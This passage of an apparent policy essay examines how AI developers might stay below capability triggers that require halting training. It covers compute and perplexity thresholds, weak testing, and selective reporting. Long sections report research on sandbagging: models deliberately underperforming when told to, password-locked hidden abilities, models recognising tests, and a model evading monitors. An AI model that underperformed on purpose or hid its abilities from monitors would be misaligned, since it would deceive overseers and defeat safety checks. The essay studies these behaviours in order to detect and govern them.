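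They can't close it completely, because methods also improve. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning could "unlock new capabilities without as much training". Suppose that each year developers need only a third as many operations to reach the same ability. After two years, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would achieve what once took 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A developer could then stay within a fixed limit on operations and still exceed the level of ability that the limit was meant to prevent.

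Bunching would be easier to detect for compute than for ability, because the same number applies to every developer. The EU's line is at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and California's law on frontier AI uses 10<sup>26</sup>. However, no count of training runs around either figure shows whether developers cluster just below it. Developers often don't disclose the necessary data. Maier points out that Moonshot, for example, gave no compute figure for K3.1 Pro. Outside estimates could easily hide a cluster. If they may be wrong by a factor of two, a run of 0.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations could be estimated at anywhere from 0.45 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

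OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed measuring the model instead. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that he wants industry-wide limits with perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of words (or pieces of words) in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Unlike a count of operations, perplexity improves when a developer finds a better training method.

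But perplexity may miss much of what changed between K3 and K3.1 Pro, because a model can learn to plan and use tools without getting better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), but has not yet proposed an exact threshold.

### What developers did at their own triggers

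OpenAI and Anthropic have reached or approached several of the triggers in their own policies since the spring of 2025.

| Trigger | Training | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, help with chemical or biological weapons, May 2025 | No pause required | Added, because the company could no longer show that the risk was low |
| OpenAI, High for biology, June 2025 | No pause required | Strengthened as models approached the level |
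| OpenAI, High for hacking, February 2026 | No pause required | Added, then strengthened with each new model |
| OpenAI, Critical for hacking, August and September 2026 | Partly paused, then resumed | Strengthened during development and before release |
| Anthropic, automated research, November 2026 | Next model's first training stage delayed by at least six weeks | General release of new advanced models paused |

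No developer in these cases stopped short of the trigger and stayed there. The companies also acted before they were certain of a crossing, which one wouldn't expect from developers trying to appear below the trigger. But crossing it meant weeks of delay and some extra computing, and a real halt would have been a much larger setback. The table also includes only cases that a developer disclosed, so it would omit a company that hid a crossing or never tested for one.

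Developers can also avoid a halt by changing their policies. OpenAI does not seem to have raised its hacking threshold to keep Astra below it, since the definition it applied in September 2026 was almost word for word the one from April 2025. It was less strict about halting development. From August 7 it believed that Astra might be Critical, yet it continued any work that met its new security rules, and on August 18 it was still putting some of those rules into effect. A strict reader could argue that all development of Astra should have stopped in the meantime. OpenAI could reply that the duty to halt applied only to a model that had reached the Critical level, and only until the company had specified the safeguards. On that reading, a developer that prepares its safeguards while it is still unsure whether a model is Critical may never have to halt.

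In the 2025 framework, OpenAI also said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). In August 2026 OpenAI began rewriting the framework, saying that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

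In February 2026, Anthropic made a larger change when it dropped its general commitment to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

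The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Karnofsky replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always allowed for changes if other developers did not make similar commitments, but he accepts that Anthropic gave people the impression of a firmer promise. Either way, Anthropic removed the duty to pause before it had to pause. That removal matters more for a halt than whether any single model was just above or below a threshold.

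### Competition and the calls for pacing

A developer that stops alone falls behind rivals that don't. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary. The signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single company from slowing down alone. SiliconANGLE reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei (*AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and Nolan reported more than 1,200 a day later (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

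Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. The letter fits at least as well with an assurance game, in which each side prefers to stop as long as the other really stops too. The invented payoffs below show the difference for one of two developers.

| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
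|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: stop | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: continue | 4 | 1 |
| Assurance game: stop | 4 | 0 |
| Assurance game: continue | 3 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, continuing is worth one point more whether or not the rival stops, so the developer won't stop without a penalty, even if it trusts the rival completely. In the assurance game, if q is the probability that the rival stops, stopping is worth 4q on average and continuing is worth 3q + (1 − q), so stopping is better once q exceeds one half. A reliable way to check on the rival could therefore be enough to make the developer stop, without any fine.

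Developers' public statements mostly fit the assurance game. Anthropic called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording of the staff letter. On November 30, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Amodei proposed in November a shared wait before a new model helps build its successor. That wait is roughly four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic accepts alone.

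Supporters of a shared limit give up little, however, while nobody has imposed one. The letter's signatories asked for the ability to slow down later and didn't commit to slowing down now. OpenAI's statement of support, quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, likewise put the need for pacing "at some point in the future". A leading company might also favour a limit to keep rivals from catching up.

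OpenAI's summer pause is stronger evidence than any of these statements, because the company made a sacrifice without knowing that others would follow. According to DIGIT, Altman said that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". OpenAI may also have had selfish reasons. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. He also expected market pressure to help determine how long such efforts last. Days before OpenAI announced its slowdown, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

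## Testing with too little effort

OpenAI interrupted some of its work on Astra once it could no longer rule out Critical hacking ability. A developer with weaker tests may continue training an equally capable model because it scores below the trigger, even if everyone involved is telling the truth.

### How one model gets different scores

Suppose testers want to know whether a model can break into a computer network. The easiest method is to type in the task, take the first answer and mark it. They can then improve the test in several ways, and each may raise the score.

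Testers can change the prompt, for example by showing the model a few solved problems or telling it to reason step by step. They can also give it tools. With a terminal, a model can run the program it has written, read the error message and fix the mistake, instead of having to write a correct program without running it. Meta once tested for hacking ability without step-by-step reasoning or tools, and took the low scores as a sign that AI models were not yet a serious threat. When other researchers allowed both, the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%, according to Stein-Perlman's *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025).

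Allowing more attempts also raises scores. If a model solves a task 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 65%. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) recounts that Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research ability, and later counted several attempts and got about 0.72. Whether a test should allow extra attempts depends on the danger it is meant to assess. An attacker knows immediately whether a break-in has worked and can try again, but someone following a faulty laboratory protocol may lose weeks.

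Computing time matters most on long tasks. Testers usually cap the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model can produce. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *More compute, more capability* that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task a person could finish in a minute, and millions for an hour-long task. A cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a trigger is often about these tasks. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

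Testers can also change the model itself. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal scores zero just like a wrong answer, so testers may need a version without that training. They can also train the model further on similar tasks. Some of the gain may be ability the model didn't have before. But if the extra training is cheap, this hardly matters for a trigger, because the developer or anyone who stole the weights could do the same.

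Improving a model after its original training often takes little compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measured such improvements by how much more training compute would have produced the same gain. For example, researchers taught a small model called Toolformer to use a calculator and a search engine, which took about 0.1% of the compute of its original training. It then beat GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much training compute, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. Most of the improvements they surveyed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute. The figures come from other researchers' papers, which probably featured tasks where each method did well, so a model's general ability would have risen by less.

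### Larger budgets for recent models

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released between May 2025 and March 2026. They used larger token budgets than usual and let each model submit up to 999 answers per task.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain from the larger budget (points) | Gain from repeated answers (points) |
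|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two gains overlap, so they can't be added together. The FrontierMath gain comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The scoring of repeated answers was also generous, because a task counted as solved if any answer was right, even when the model couldn't identify the right one. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 when they didn't.

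The small gains in the table are also useful. On HealthBench, scores stopped rising before the models reached the usual 16,000 tokens. A developer can test at several token budgets to show that scores have levelled off, which is much better evidence of a limit than one low score. If scores are still rising at the largest budget tested, the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Even if scores level off, the limit applies only to that set-up, since better tools or further training might raise it.

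Extra budget helps newer models more. AISI estimates that with 2.5 million tokens, the best recent models complete hacking tasks that take a human about 2 hours 80% of the time, and that raising the budget to 50 million tokens increases that task length to about 14 hours. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with the security company Irregular, reports that older models usually stalled early and that this began to change with models from November 2025. A budget that was adequate for last year's model can therefore be too small for this year's, even if no one has weakened the test.

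### Why weak testing is the easiest way to stay below

A French firm with 55 employees must misreport its headcount to appear smaller, but a developer can make its model appear less capable by truthfully reporting that it solved 34 of 100 tasks and omitting what it might have done with more help.

Weak testing also saves money, although the saving can be tiny. AISI's hacking runs cost about $10 each on average with a limit of 50 million tokens, and none cost more than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in its suite would cost about $3,550. Training a model specially for a test is far more expensive. Raising the token limit also becomes expensive eventually. Each doubling of AISI's budget added roughly the same number of points, so each further gain costs about twice as much as the one before, and testers can always defend stopping on grounds of cost.

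They may also sincerely believe they have done enough. A team that gets an alarming score will probably check it for mistakes, because a lot depends on it, while a team that gets a reassuring score has less reason to look for a missing tool or formatting error that held the model back. If only the first team checks its score, reported scores will be too low on average, even if both teams are honest. The pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic could have this effect without anyone deciding to deceive.

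### An invented example with a trigger at 50%

Suppose a developer must halt training when its model can solve 50% of a certain kind of task. It tests the same model on 100 such tasks with three set-ups. Any set-up that includes extra training uses separate practice tasks, so that the model can't memorise the test answers.

| Set-up | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt, one attempt, small budget | 34% | 25% to 43% |
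| Larger budget | 47% | 37% to 57% |
| Larger budget and extra training | 58% | 48% to 68% |

The intervals come from the standard approximation

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score and n the number of tasks. For the larger budget this gives 0.47 ± 0.098. The developer can say that the model scored below 50%, but the interval reaches about 57%, so the result can't rule out a crossing.

The basic set-up's interval allows only for luck in which tasks were in the test, not for anything the testers failed to try. Its result seems the clearest only because the whole interval lies below 50%. Adding tasks narrows the interval but still doesn't account for methods the testers didn't try. With about 1,070 tasks and a score of 47%, the top of the interval would fall just below 50%. The developer could then announce that it had ruled out a crossing, even though some extra training would take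 the same model to 58%.

### Who has to prove it

Even a score of 58% doesn't prove that the model is above the trigger, because the interval starts at 48%, which is below it. A regulator that has to prove with this test that the model is above the trigger needs a score of at least 60%, while a developer that has to prove the model is below it needs 40% or less. A score from 41% to 59% proves neither, so whichever side has the burden of proof loses.

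Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly put this burden on themselves by adding safeguards when they could not rule out a dangerous ability. Under the bill from Sanders and Casar, prosecutors would presumably have to prove the ability beyond reasonable doubt before anyone went to prison. A civil order to stop training could require less proof.

Putting the burden on the developer could force a halt even when the risk is low. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in that argument alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests. If a halt had depended on the original report, Anthropic might have had to stop over a model that METR considered low-risk.

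According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's usual tests had become too easy to be informative, so its case rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic had counted one missing answer in the survey as a "no". METR was satisfied with Anthropic's planned corrections to how it presented the evidence, but not with its reasoning.

Putting the burden of proof on the developer also does little to prevent weak tests. In the example, a developer that had to show that its model had not crossed the threshold could do so by submitting the 34% result. It would have a reason to add tasks, which narrow the interval, but not better tools, which raise the score. Such a rule therefore also needs a minimum standard of elicitation.

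Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer, in which protective measures begin below the level that seems dangerous. In the example, a buffer equal to the 24-point gap between the basic set-up and the trained model would start the duty at 26%. That would be too strict for a developer that had already done the extra training. A regulator could instead allow a smaller buffer for more thorough tests, which would give developers a reason to run them.

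### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

In August 2025, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to find the upper limit of the model's dangerous abilities. Anyone would be able to retrain the model once it was public, so testing only the released version would have missed much of what an attacker could do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI simulated a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing.

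The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without damaging its other abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialised data, including laboratory protocols in which another model had planted errors. For hacking, they gave it a terminal and security software and trained it on 264 practice challenges.

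The released model refused every question on one biology test, which asks for written answers about making biological threats, so it scored zero. After the training, it beat the experts' baseline of about 20%, but it still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The training made little difference in hacking. The score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and every version failed the simulated networks unless it received hints. Other methods, such as choosing the best of several possible next steps, added no more than four points.

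Wallace and colleagues explain the contrast by noting that most of the biology gains came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, and browsing rarely helped with them. The model failed these tasks mainly because it managed its time badly, misused tools or gave up too soon, and its earlier training had already covered general skills such as managing time and using tools.

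OpenAI compared the retrained model with o3, an earlier model it had judged to be below its High level. In OpenAI's own tests, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one biology test and lower on the others, and it never beat o3 at hacking. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field.

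This was a serious search for abilities that OpenAI had a commercial reason not to find, because a High result would have made the release hard to justify. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have brought out the model's full abilities. Their training data were limited, their tools were simple, and they did not add back the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

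The conclusion also depends on o3 being below High. Stein-Perlman objects that OpenAI never explained how it knew this, even though o3 had matched or beaten experts on three of its four biology tests. If OpenAI misjudged o3, thorough fine-tuning of gpt-oss would not correct the mistake.

### Critics and company replies

Stein-Perlman's clearest evidence of underelicitation comes from two tests of the same model. On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had earlier measured 0.51. Anthropic gave its newer Sonnet 3.7 a score of 0.24, so the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models.

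Anthropic had said in its report that the scores were not directly comparable because of "internal infrastructural differences", which it aimed to reduce. Stein-Perlman calls this obfuscation, but admits that METR's way of reporting results is complicated and that he hasn't investigated it. Some of the gap may therefore come from scoring rather than effort.

He also criticises Anthropic for giving models only one attempt at some tasks. The company had previously planned to allow ten, reasoning that a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably improve easily. Meta responded to the earlier criticism by listing the lack of reasoning and tools as a "limitation" in the next version of its tests, but it kept the same method. He says his examples are "cherry-picked" because companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. The examples show that large underestimates happen, but not how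 often.

Other reviewers found gaps in what companies disclose. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with a reporting standard called STREAM, and found all three weak on listing their elicitation conditions in detail. Without those details, readers can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's limited ability or a test that failed to bring out what it can do.

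### What the EU Code requires

The European Union has the most detailed standard. The safety and security chapter of its *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models can comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign the Code must use elicitation that is "at least state-of-the-art" and minimises the risk of underelicitation and deception by the model, including sandbagging. The Code mentions computing time, tools, prompts and fine-tuning as ways to do this.

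It also requires testers to at least match both what the relevant misusers could get out of the model and the conditions in which people are expected to use it. If the developer in the invented example sells its model with good tools and a large token budget, the basic set-up that scored 34% would not be enough. The Code's definition of use includes use by the developer itself, which matters for a trigger about automated AI research because the most capable users there are probably the developer's own staff.

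The testers need enough computing power, engineering help and time, and access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Developers must normally bring in qualified outside evaluators. If they can't find any, they must take the extra uncertainty into account. They must keep detailed descriptions of their tests for at least ten years and give them to the EU's AI Office on request, but the public may see only a summary.

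The Code sets no number of attempts or tokens, which keeps it from going out of date but leaves room for argument about what counts as state of the art. Signing is optional, since developers may comply with the Act in other ways. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce the rules, for example by demanding information or access to a model.

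The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) compared the published reports of eight companies with the Code's standard. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each described several elicitation methods. OpenAI, for instance, allowed 12 attempts at hacking challenges, but did not specify which of its tests used custom training. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud mentioned no elicitation methods, though they may have used some.

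Some companies have also promised to halt development under certain conditions without promising to test thoroughly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eight company policies that set such conditions. Two of them, from Magic and NVIDIA, are missing from its list of policies that cover elicitation.

### Negligence, cost limits and intent

Honest testers also use small budgets. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI capped some of its own tests at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable, and said openly that the cap limited the models' success. An ordinary cost limit should look similar. The tester sets it in advance, applies it to every model, publishes it, and doesn't treat the score as a maximum. The cost avoided should also be large relative to the tester's resources. A small company can reasonably say that it can't afford a million-dollar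 training run, but a frontier developer can't reasonably say the same about a few thousand dollars' worth of tokens.

A developer is negligent if it relies on a low score when it should have known that the test was too weak. For example, scores may still have been rising when the budget ran out, or the model may have kept failing because it formatted its answers wrongly. A regulator could judge this by comparing the test with published methods and with the developer's own products. Meta's first test could have been an innocent mistake, but Meta chose to keep the method after outsiders had shown its effect. It did disclose the limitation, which warned careful readers.

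To show intent, an investigator would need evidence that the developer chose the weak test because of the result it expected. In the invented example, the developer might have planned the extra training, seen the 47%, and then cancelled it, or its engineers might have warned in writing that the model would probably pass with better tools. A budget that shrinks as scores approach the trigger would be suspicious too, especially if the developer can't explain the change.

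Reviewers can also compare a developer's tests for dangerous abilities with the tests it runs when it wants a high score. In its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian research centre Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results. Some depended on internal testing software or large computing budgets, which Simula notes is common across the industry. A developer that gets such results knows how to draw out a model's abilities. If it used ten attempts and a large computing budget to advertise its model's programming skill, but one attempt and a small budget to test the same model for hacking, it would have to explain why.

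## Deliberate underperformance in tests

Even a test with good tools, a large budget and many attempts gives a misleading score if the model deliberately performs below its ability. *AI Sandbagging* (2025), by van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, defines sandbagging as "strategic underperformance on an evaluation". This excludes a model that fails because the task is too hard or its tools are too poor. An open refusal doesn't count either, since testers can see it and deal with it.

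Deliberate underperformance may be the developer's strategy. A company could train its model to fail a regulator's test, much as Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the emissions test. Somebody has to decide to do this and carry it out, so some people will know about it, and there will probably be files that record it.

A model may also underperform deliberately without the developer's involvement. Suppose that in training it has acquired some goal, and has also learned that developers restrict or retrain models with dangerous abilities. Failing the test would then serve its goal. The developer could test carefully, publish every result and still report a false one unknowingly. French firms don't face this problem, because their employees don't act to keep themselves off the tax return.

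Some cases fit neither description. Taylor and colleagues warn that testers who train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests might remove only the open refusals and leave a model that answers badly instead. The score would be just as wrong as if someone had planned this.

### Underperforming on request

Van der Weij and colleagues tested whether models could sandbag. They told leading models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and the models did so while keeping their scores on general tests. A regulator therefore can't assume that a model with strong general scores and a weak biology score is really weak in biology. The researchers also trained models to hide particular abilities unless the input contained a password. The effect carried over to tests they had not used in training, including WMDP, a set of questions about knowledge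 useful for making weapons.

Newer models are surprisingly bad at deliberately underperforming. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked two of them to score a set fraction of their normal result on four-option multiple-choice questions.

| Requested share of normal score | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% |
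| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% |
| 20% (30% for Gemini) | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Guessing would give about 25%. A model is very unlikely to score 1.2% unless it recognises the right answers and avoids them, so a score that low is strong evidence of ability. A firm can declare exactly 49 employees, but a model that underperforms to appear slightly weaker may score too low and reveal the deliberate underperformance.

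A developer has more control because it can alter the model itself. Gan and colleagues altered a small open model and brought its score to within 1.9 points of the target on average. At the lowest scores, however, up to 97% of its new mistakes fell on a single answer letter, whereas a naturally weaker model spread its mistakes across all four. Testers could check for such patterns, but Gan and colleagues found that somebody who knew about the check could defeat it.

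### The UK auditing game

In December 2025 Taylor and colleagues published the results of a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models. It trained two, Cedar and Oak, to underperform, and kept a way to unlock their full ability as proof that they were underperforming. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were benign, although the red team gave two of them harmless quirks, such as switching languages mid-answer.

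The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging. In the first phase, it spent up to 160 person-hours reading answers, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows how likely the blue team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | What it really was | After phase one | After phase two |
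|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on one hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team's verdict counted as correct if it put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagging model, or at 50% or less for a benign one. It got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin would have got two or three right. The scoring rule probably pushed the team's estimates towards the extremes, but the mistakes were real. After the first phase, the team said Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy.

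Reading the answers had worked fairly well in an easier trial game, where the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models and raised no false alarms. In the final game, the team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's answers, because its mistakes resembled those of a weaker model. Ordinary mistakes by the benign models, however, looked deliberate. An automated reviewer accused Baobab partly because its score of 49.9% was so close to 50%.

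Yew is the most worrying case for a halt rule. It was a small model that the red team had padded to look larger. The blue team expected more from a model of its apparent size and mistook real weakness for deliberate underperformance. A regulator that expects every new model to beat the last one could make the same mistake about a developer that had really halted.

Changing the prompts worked no better, because it raised the scores of some benign models as much as those of the sandbagging ones. Sometimes even unrelated text had the same effect. Probes, simple classifiers for detecting signs of deception in a model's internal activity, flagged Cedar on many tests. But Baobab's quirks also triggered them, they failed on Oak, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

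Training worked best. When the blue team trained Cedar on one correct solution from a test, its hidden ability came back. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking test. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points, compared with only 13 from unlocking it. Training also raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, though Baobab hadn't hidden anything. A rise after training is therefore good evidence that testers could get more out of a model, but it doesn't reliably show that anyone held the model back on purpose.

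False alarms matter more when sandbagging is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models sandbag, and a method catches 45 of them but also flags a fifth of the 950 benign ones. Only 45 of the 235 flagged models, or 19%, are sandbagging.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use training to remove any sandbagging instead of trying to prove it exists. This approach suits a trigger based on real ability, where the cause of a low score matters mainly for penalties.

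The game involved only one blue team and, counting the trial, ten models, so it can't give reliable detection rates. Both sandbagging models in the final came from the same original model. The red team built in the underperformance directly, as a dishonest developer might. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might have to work out a plan in its written reasoning, which would make it easier to catch. It might also resist training in a way that Cedar and Oak did not.

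### Recovering withheld ability

In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (October 2026), Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues built models to resist elicitation, training them to look for flaws in software but not report the ones a weaker overseer would probably miss. These models withhold findings rather than fail a test, but an investigator has the same problem of getting them to reveal what they know.

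The original model found 71% of the hard flaws. An earlier type of test model, locked with a password, reported under 1% of them when asked directly, but 39% after repeated questioning and 61% after a little training on the task. The most resistant model that Finke and colleagues built reported none under questioning and only 8% after the same training. General training on unrelated conversations also had little effect at first. Normal behaviour returned only after eight times the standard amount, when the model reported 40% of the hard flaws, and further training made its answers incoherent.

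The auditing game's success with a single example may therefore be due more to the models in the game than to the method. Finke and colleagues did have an advantage that a real developer might lack, since they knew many of the methods that investigators would use. Their model also named the hidden flaws when it reasoned in writing. The investigators in the experiment weren't allowed to see that reasoning, but anyone with access to it could have caught the model.

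In November, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues had more success by working inside the model (*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, 2026). They told four open models to underperform, found the small components whose connections to the rest of the model changed most, and adjusted only those. These are the scores on WMDP, the test of weapons-related knowledge.

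| Model | While underperforming | After the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.8% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.3% | 63.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.5% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 48.8% | 57.5% |

A simpler version, which switched the components off, recovered less but lowered the models' honest scores on a general test by at most 1.25 points. It matters that the drop was small, because a method that harmed honest models would itself produce misleadingly low scores.

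The adjustment was less impressive on models that researchers had trained to underperform. On the two models locked with a password, showing the model five worked examples did about as well or better. All of these methods for changing a model require access to its weights, which developers of closed models rarely give to outsiders. Neither study included a model that had begun to sandbag by itself.

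### Recognising a test

To underperform only in tests, a model has to tell them apart from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 records of tests and 333 of real use and asked which were which. The models' AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

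They also often mistook real use for tests. When six models judged only real coding sessions, they labelled the sessions as tests about half the time. A model that underperformed whenever it classified a session as a test would often underperform for real programmers, who might well complain.

Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, which doesn't show that they think about being tested unprompted. But Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, mentions significantly more often than earlier models that it is being tested. According to Forkast, the research organisation Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity of all six models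 examined differed between tests and ordinary use.

At least one outside evaluator has declined to judge how well-behaved a frontier model was because the model so often said it was being tested. This is probably less of a problem for tests of ability, since a model that knows it is being tested may simply try to pass. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites two studies that support distinguishing whether a model recognises a test from how it behaves. Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so one can improve without the other.

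### Sandbagging without instruction

Models have underperformed without being told to, but the known cases come from experiments, including work from 2024 cited by Niyigaba and colleagues. Researchers typically construct a situation in which a high score would work against the model, so the results are better evidence that underperformance can happen than of how often it does.

The broadest evidence on whether models sandbag in ordinary testing comes from the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which draws on two years of research into more than 30 advanced systems. The report found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but gave no evidence that any had tried to spontaneously, according to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), by the law firm CMS.

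Models have since become better at deliberate underperformance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, when instructed to, can underperform in evaluations without the company's monitors noticing. It is also less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI says it found this mostly by telling the model to evade monitoring, so the finding is about ability rather than inclination. It also says that Astra otherwise respected security limits better than its predecessor.

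But it weakens the reassurance that monitoring can give. In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 models are sandbagging, and we can assume for simplicity that the monitor never raises a false alarm. If it catches 90% of the sandbagging models, 5 remain among the 955 it clears, or about 0.5%. If it catches only 10%, 45 remain among 995, or about 4.5%, hardly better than the 5% before monitoring.

Astra's results are some evidence against deliberate underperformance. OpenAI judged Astra Critical for hacking, so if it was holding back in those tests, it didn't hold back enough to stay below the trigger. It could still have underperformed on other tests.

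## Selective choice and reporting of results

OpenAI published the result that put Astra above its trigger. A less candid developer could have tested the same model thoroughly several times and published only the results that suited it, without reporting a single false number.

### Choices that leave every number true

A developer saves many versions of a model during training and chooses which to test. Suppose the score on a dangerous task is rising by two points a week, and the developer tests a version saved four weeks before training ends. If that version scores 46%, the finished model would score about 54%, but the developer reports only the 46%. The developer may have tested early because testing takes time and it wanted the results before release, not because it was hiding anything.

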